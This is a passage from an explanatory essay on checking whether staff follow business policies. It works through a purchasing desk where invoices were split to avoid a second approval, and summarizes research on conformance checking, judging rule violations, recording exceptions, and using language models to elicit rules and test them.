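In the version of the log where staff skipped the second approval on 20 purchases, the other 980 purchases have a fitness of 1, and the average for the whole log is about 0.997. A manager who saw only the average might think the desk followed the policy almost perfectly, although a fifth of its large purchases had only one approval. The list of mismatched cases is much more useful than the average.

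Rehse and colleagues report that companies still don't widely use conformance checking. Many of the techniques need a lot of computing power and a map that a company may not have. They also mostly check the order of steps, whereas the desk's policy depends on an amount.

### Showing an expert the map

Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models*, combined a log of 144,046 claims with an expert's knowledge at UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. The expert first described the process without seeing a map of it, and OpenAI's o3 model then asked six follow-up questions. One was about "Unblock Claim 2", a step the expert had mentioned but that was not in the log's list of activities, and the expert admitted that it didn't exist.

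The model turned the expert's answers into rules for the software that drew the map. These rules barely improved the map, partly because they covered things the software could already work out from the log. When the researchers showed the expert the map, the expert found several mistakes. For example, it allowed rejected claims to receive a type of block meant only for accepted ones, and it allowed a client to object to a payment that nobody had ordered. With rules based on these comments, the software drew a map that the expert considered closer to the real process. The expert then found one more major error, and a single extra rule improved the map again.

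Like the doctor who helped build PUFF, this expert was more useful when given something to correct. But the study covers one process and gives no score for how much the map improved. The expert's corrections also mixed what happens with what ought to happen. If staff had used the wrong block on some rejected claims, the corrected map would hide those cases, which somebody should ask about.

### Deciding which departures to keep

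A mismatch may be harmful, harmless or an improvement. *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations* (Grohs, Cordes and Rehse, 2025) gives analysts five steps for deciding which, and they stop as soon as one step settles the matter. The steps are based on 32 papers, interviews with six practitioners and a discussion with three researchers.

| Step | What the analyst considers | Possible verdict | Action |
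|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recording error | Quality of the data | False alarm | Filter it out |
| 2. Error in the map | Whether the map is correct and suits the process | False alarm | Filter it out and perhaps correct the map |
| 3. Justified exception | Type of case; circumstances outside the organization's control | Exception | Filter it out and perhaps add it to the map |
| 4. Impact | Compliance, outcome, performance, standardization | Neutral | Ignore it |
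| 5. Possible response | Effectiveness and cost of responding | Not worth a response, positive or negative | Ignore, adopt or prevent it |

The first three steps cover one case at a time. For instance, a tax bill without a purchase order is a justified exception because tax payments never have purchase orders. The last two cover similar cases together, because a single case may have gone well or badly by chance.

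In one of their examples, a company closes a customer's invoice without recording a payment. Nothing suggests a recording error or a faulty map, and skipping the payment is hard to justify as an exception. Skipping it saves time, but the company may not get its money, so the impact is negative. Software could keep the invoice open until the payment arrives, and this would probably cost less than the missing payments. The company should therefore prevent the departure.

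Eight experienced practitioners tried the steps on invented cases. None thought a factor was missing, and several said the early checks were easy to forget without a guide. Grohs and colleagues didn't score the verdicts, because the short descriptions left too much to interpretation. The trial therefore suggests that analysts find the steps usable, but it doesn't show whether the steps lead to good decisions. The fourth step is probably the hardest, because the same departure can save time and break a rule. Grohs and colleagues note that analysts usually take such trade-offs to management.

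### Asking whether someone broke the rule

The wording of a question can change the verdict. An analyst might show Ben the policy and ask whether Ana broke it, or ask him only about the facts, such as whether two invoices were for the same order, and let software decide whether she broke the policy. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two approaches give different results.

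They invented four codes, each prohibiting three features. A dress code banned high skin exposure, text or images on clothes, and short shorts or skirts. A school meal code banned high sugar content, a lot of fried food, and less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. An apartment building's code banned dogs that were large, poorly groomed, or aggressive-looking. A forum's code banned comments that were threatening, obscene, or negative about characteristics such as race or religion.

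The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each code. For every item, 20 people who had not seen the code said whether each of the three features was present. If a person reported any of the features, the researchers counted that as judging that the item broke the code. Another 20 people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then chose the features that justified their answer.

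Answers from people who were asked only about features implied more violations under all four codes. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5 percent of individual comments and 37.8 percent of individual meals, including 63 percent of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

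People judging the code also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, so the gap was not only a result of combining three answers. A third group judged the features after hearing what the judgment was for, such as whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", and still differed from the people judging the code. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether people gave their verdict before or after considering the features, or whether the question was about compliance or violation. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone, but they didn't test this explanation.

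The gap persisted when the researchers trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, treating the judgments of people who had read the code as correct. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and found too many violations. Corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels, or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data, would have reduced accuracy by about as much.

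The participants were online workers with no stake in the invented codes, and the researchers had chosen items in which at least one feature was arguably present. Auditors judging real colleagues might be more or less lenient. Still, the study suggests that if a company wants to know whether people think a departure broke the policy, it should show them the policy and the whole case and ask them that question directly.

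It also weakens the case for elicited rules. An agent that checks the facts and applies an expert's rule, much as MYCIN did, may reach a different verdict than the expert would have on the same case. It will probably be stricter, especially in close cases, which a company worried about fraud might prefer. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether the correct way to apply a rule is to judge the facts first or the violation first.

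### Recording an exception with O-I-B-A-R

A verdict on one case isn't enough for an agent to know what to do in the next. Li and Zhao propose a method called O-I-B-A-R (OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION, RESULT) for turning failures into reusable rules. The table applies it to the earlier customer-service example and to the purchasing desk.

| Part | Customer service | Purchasing desk |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN: a judgment that could fail | In a refund dispute, show empathy before discussing a solution | Hold a large order until Chloe approves it |
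| IS: when it holds | The customer is upset and hasn't said what they want | Chloe has left for the weekend, but the goods can wait |
| BUT: a case where it failed | The customer kept asking for the refund amount and grew more frustrated | Chloe had left for the weekend, and a factory stood idle without the part |
| What separates the two | What the customer needs | The cost of waiting |
| Question when this is unknown | Does the customer want to be heard, or want a figure? | What will it cost if this order waits until Monday? |
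| ACTION | Give the amount, conditions and timing | Ask a deputy to approve the order |
| RESULT | The customer accepts, or objects that others got more | The part arrives, or the deputy is away too |

The BUT has to be a real failure, because a BUT that only reverses the IS adds no information. The two cases should also differ in only one relevant way. If the desk compared the idle factory with an ordinary Tuesday purchase, Chloe's absence and the urgency would both differ, so Li and Zhao would split that into two comparisons. A result can confirm the rule, move a limit or reveal a missing variable. For example, the customer who objects that others got more has raised fairness, which the rule didn't cover.

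Answering the question in the fifth row is also a specific job for people. An agent can be told to call the factory whenever it doesn't know the cost of waiting, whereas an agent told to send "complex cases" to a person has to guess which cases are complex.

Nobody has yet tested O-I-B-A-R on real staff or AI systems. Li and Zhao include only a short program that illustrates a logical point: if a record shows only whether the usual condition holds, an agent using it can't distinguish a case that needs a different action from one that needs a question. They suggest giving people or AI systems the same rules with and without the additions and comparing their mistakes on unusual cases. They also acknowledge that repertory grids and the critical decision method already use contrasts or past incidents to draw out what experts know.

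### Language models that choose the questions

A language model could do some of this questioning. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a model chooses each question after reading the conversation so far. They tested invented cases for the person to judge, yes-or-no questions and open-ended questions. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three topics: articles they might read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked questions for five minutes and then predicted the person's answers to new cases.

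The researchers compared these predictions with ones based on short paragraphs other participants wrote about their own preferences. The questions led to better predictions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on every topic, though the study was too small to confirm this for the topic of stolen bread. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph.

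For email addresses, predictions based on the written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". This could have been chance, but it illustrates why an interviewer should try a stated rule on a few cases before writing it down.

Later work focuses on what to ask next. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), a model asking about films moved from broad topics such as genre to details such as special effects. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes an agent that asks what people need from a new website, each time picking a relevant topic it hasn't covered enough. Such an agent might have helped the knowledge engineer who nearly finished a project without hearing about the blue widgets.

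A model's own preferences can also affect which information it pursues. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studies this effect in a simulation and notes that other people may value different information. A model interviewing Ana might ask at length about delivery times but never about whether she is related to a supplier. Giving it mismatched cases from the log would help by making it ask about things it might otherwise skip.

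The model also has to detect unclear answers. Norouzifar and colleagues gave seven models 12 deliberately vague or faulty statements, including one that a claim should not be subject to "two conflicting actions". In nearly every case, o3 asked a relevant question or declined to write a rule. DeepSeek Chat and the small GPT-4.1 nano consistently wrote rules anyway. Newer models may well do better, but a company should test how a model handles unclear answers before letting it write policies.

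The model could also draft a rule from the records for staff to correct. Like the guide in the tutoring study by Cho and colleagues, the draft might contain things the staff would not have thought to say.

### The split invoices

In the earlier example, staff split 60 of the desk's 100 large purchases into two invoices. Checking each invoice in the log against the policy finds nothing wrong, so the company first has to suspect splitting, perhaps because a new clerk mentions it or software such as SWORD flags it. Suppose an analyst then groups the invoices by supplier and week and finds 75 pairs that add up to more than $10,000. Sixty of these are split purchases, and the other 15 are unrelated purchases.

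The analyst could start with a dozen pairs, some from Fridays and some from midweek, along with a few large purchases that did get a second approval. A random dozen would have only a 16 percent chance of including the order from Ana's cousin, so the company should also check the owners of all suppliers against any family ties staff have declared, which doesn't require an interview.

Different people can explain different parts of a case.

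| Who | Question | What the answer helps settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | What was happening when you asked for two invoices? What would you have done if Chloe had been in? | Why she split the purchase |
| Ben | Did you know that both invoices were for one order? | Whether his approval covered the full amount |
| Chloe | Could you have approved it from home? | Whether anyone needed to split it |
| The factory's manager | What would waiting until Monday have cost? | Whether it was urgent |
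| The supplier | Who suggested two invoices? | Whether the idea came from the desk |
| The policy's author | Did this break the policy? Should the order have gone ahead anyway? | What the company wants next time |

The last two questions need separate answers, because the author might say that Ana broke the policy and was right to.

The company can then go through the five steps. The 15 unrelated pairs are false alarms. The investigation also exposed a mistake in the company's check, which counts invoices although the policy refers to purchases. In 25 of the splits, Chloe was away and a factory was waiting. Ana couldn't do anything about that, so these might count as exceptions, but the company can prevent more of them by naming a deputy. In another 34, Ana saved an hour and removed a protection against fraud. Software that adds up the invoices for each order would stop that cheaply.

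The cousin's order went through the same steps as those 34. An analyst who grouped similar cases would put it with them and recommend the same software. Grohs and colleagues left intent out of their method because a well-meant departure can still do harm. That makes sense for improving a process, but here Ana's intent is the reason to investigate.

The company might write down the following:

> Add up all invoices for one order. If the total is above $10,000, get a second approver before the order goes out, so that no single person can send that much money to a fake supplier. Never ask a supplier to split an invoice. If Chloe is away and the order can't wait, ask the deputy. If you don't know whether it can wait, ask the factory.

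The note should also give the date and, for each sentence, the cases it is based on and the person who supplied it. The developers then have to correct the training data, or a model trained by imitation will still learn to split most large purchases. They could keep the log's information on suppliers and accounting codes, and replace each split with what Ana should have done.

### Testing the model on boundary cases

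The company should test the model on cases near the rule's limits, as Garg and colleagues did with refunds of exactly £50. The test could include an order of exactly $10,000, two $7,000 invoices for one order, two $7,000 invoices for unrelated orders, and an urgent order when the deputy is also away. The people who settled the rule should write the answers in advance. They can't take the answers from the log, because staff most often handled large purchases by splitting them.

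A language model can suggest test questions, but someone who knows the desk should review them. Garg and colleagues noticed that questions written by AI agents sometimes tested general business knowledge or left out the exception that mattered. They recommend also giving the questions to someone who hasn't seen the lesson. If a model that had never seen the desk's rule did as well as the company's model, the test would be little evidence that the company's model had learned the rule.

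Some tests should involve several rules at once. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, created 30 simulated companies and sent chatbots requests that required them to follow more than one policy in the same reply. Across nine models, the error rate was 33.1 percent. The purchasing desk could test an urgent order from a supplier that has just changed its bank details. The factory needs the order quickly, but the rule about bank details requires a phone call first.

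### What asking costs

If each of the six people spends ten minutes on a pair, reviewing a dozen pairs takes 12 hours of staff time and reviewing all 75 takes 75 hours. Balagopalan and colleagues paid online workers about $24,000 for their labels, at rates meant to reach at least $12 an hour. They found that judging violations took longer than identifying features. Purchasing managers earn much more than $12 an hour, so a company can probably afford their verdicts only on cases where the answer is in doubt.

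People may also keep quiet to avoid blame. Li and Zhao point out that copier technicians told their war stories to colleagues, whereas an O-I-B-A-R record can be a dated account of a failure that managers can trace to a particular person.

Silence can also make a set of rules look complete. Li and Zhao give a formula for how likely the next case is to reveal a variable that the rules don't cover. If T cases in a row reveal nothing new, then with 95 percent confidence that chance is at most

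> 1 − 0.05^(1/T)

or about 6 percent after 50 cases. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, that the work isn't changing, and that people report what went wrong. If Ana stops mentioning her workarounds, the company will get the same reassuring figure.

Li and Zhao suggest that companies consider keeping these records separate from performance and disciplinary files, and deciding who may read the original stories. The company could promise not to punish staff for departures they made to get the work done. It could hardly promise the same for payments to relatives, so anyone who made such a payment would have a reason to claim the order was urgent.

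Even honest explanations may be wrong. Ana might believe that she splits invoices only in emergencies, just as the shoppers sincerely denied that a stocking's position had influenced them. Balagopalan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's views of ambiguous facts shifted to support the verdict they were forming. They also note that officials give reasons for many decisions only if someone challenges them.

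The interviewer can reduce this problem by asking soon after the purchase and checking the answer against a record that Ana didn't create, such as Chloe's calendar or the factory's schedule. If neither shows an emergency in 34 of the 60 cases, her explanation doesn't describe what she did.
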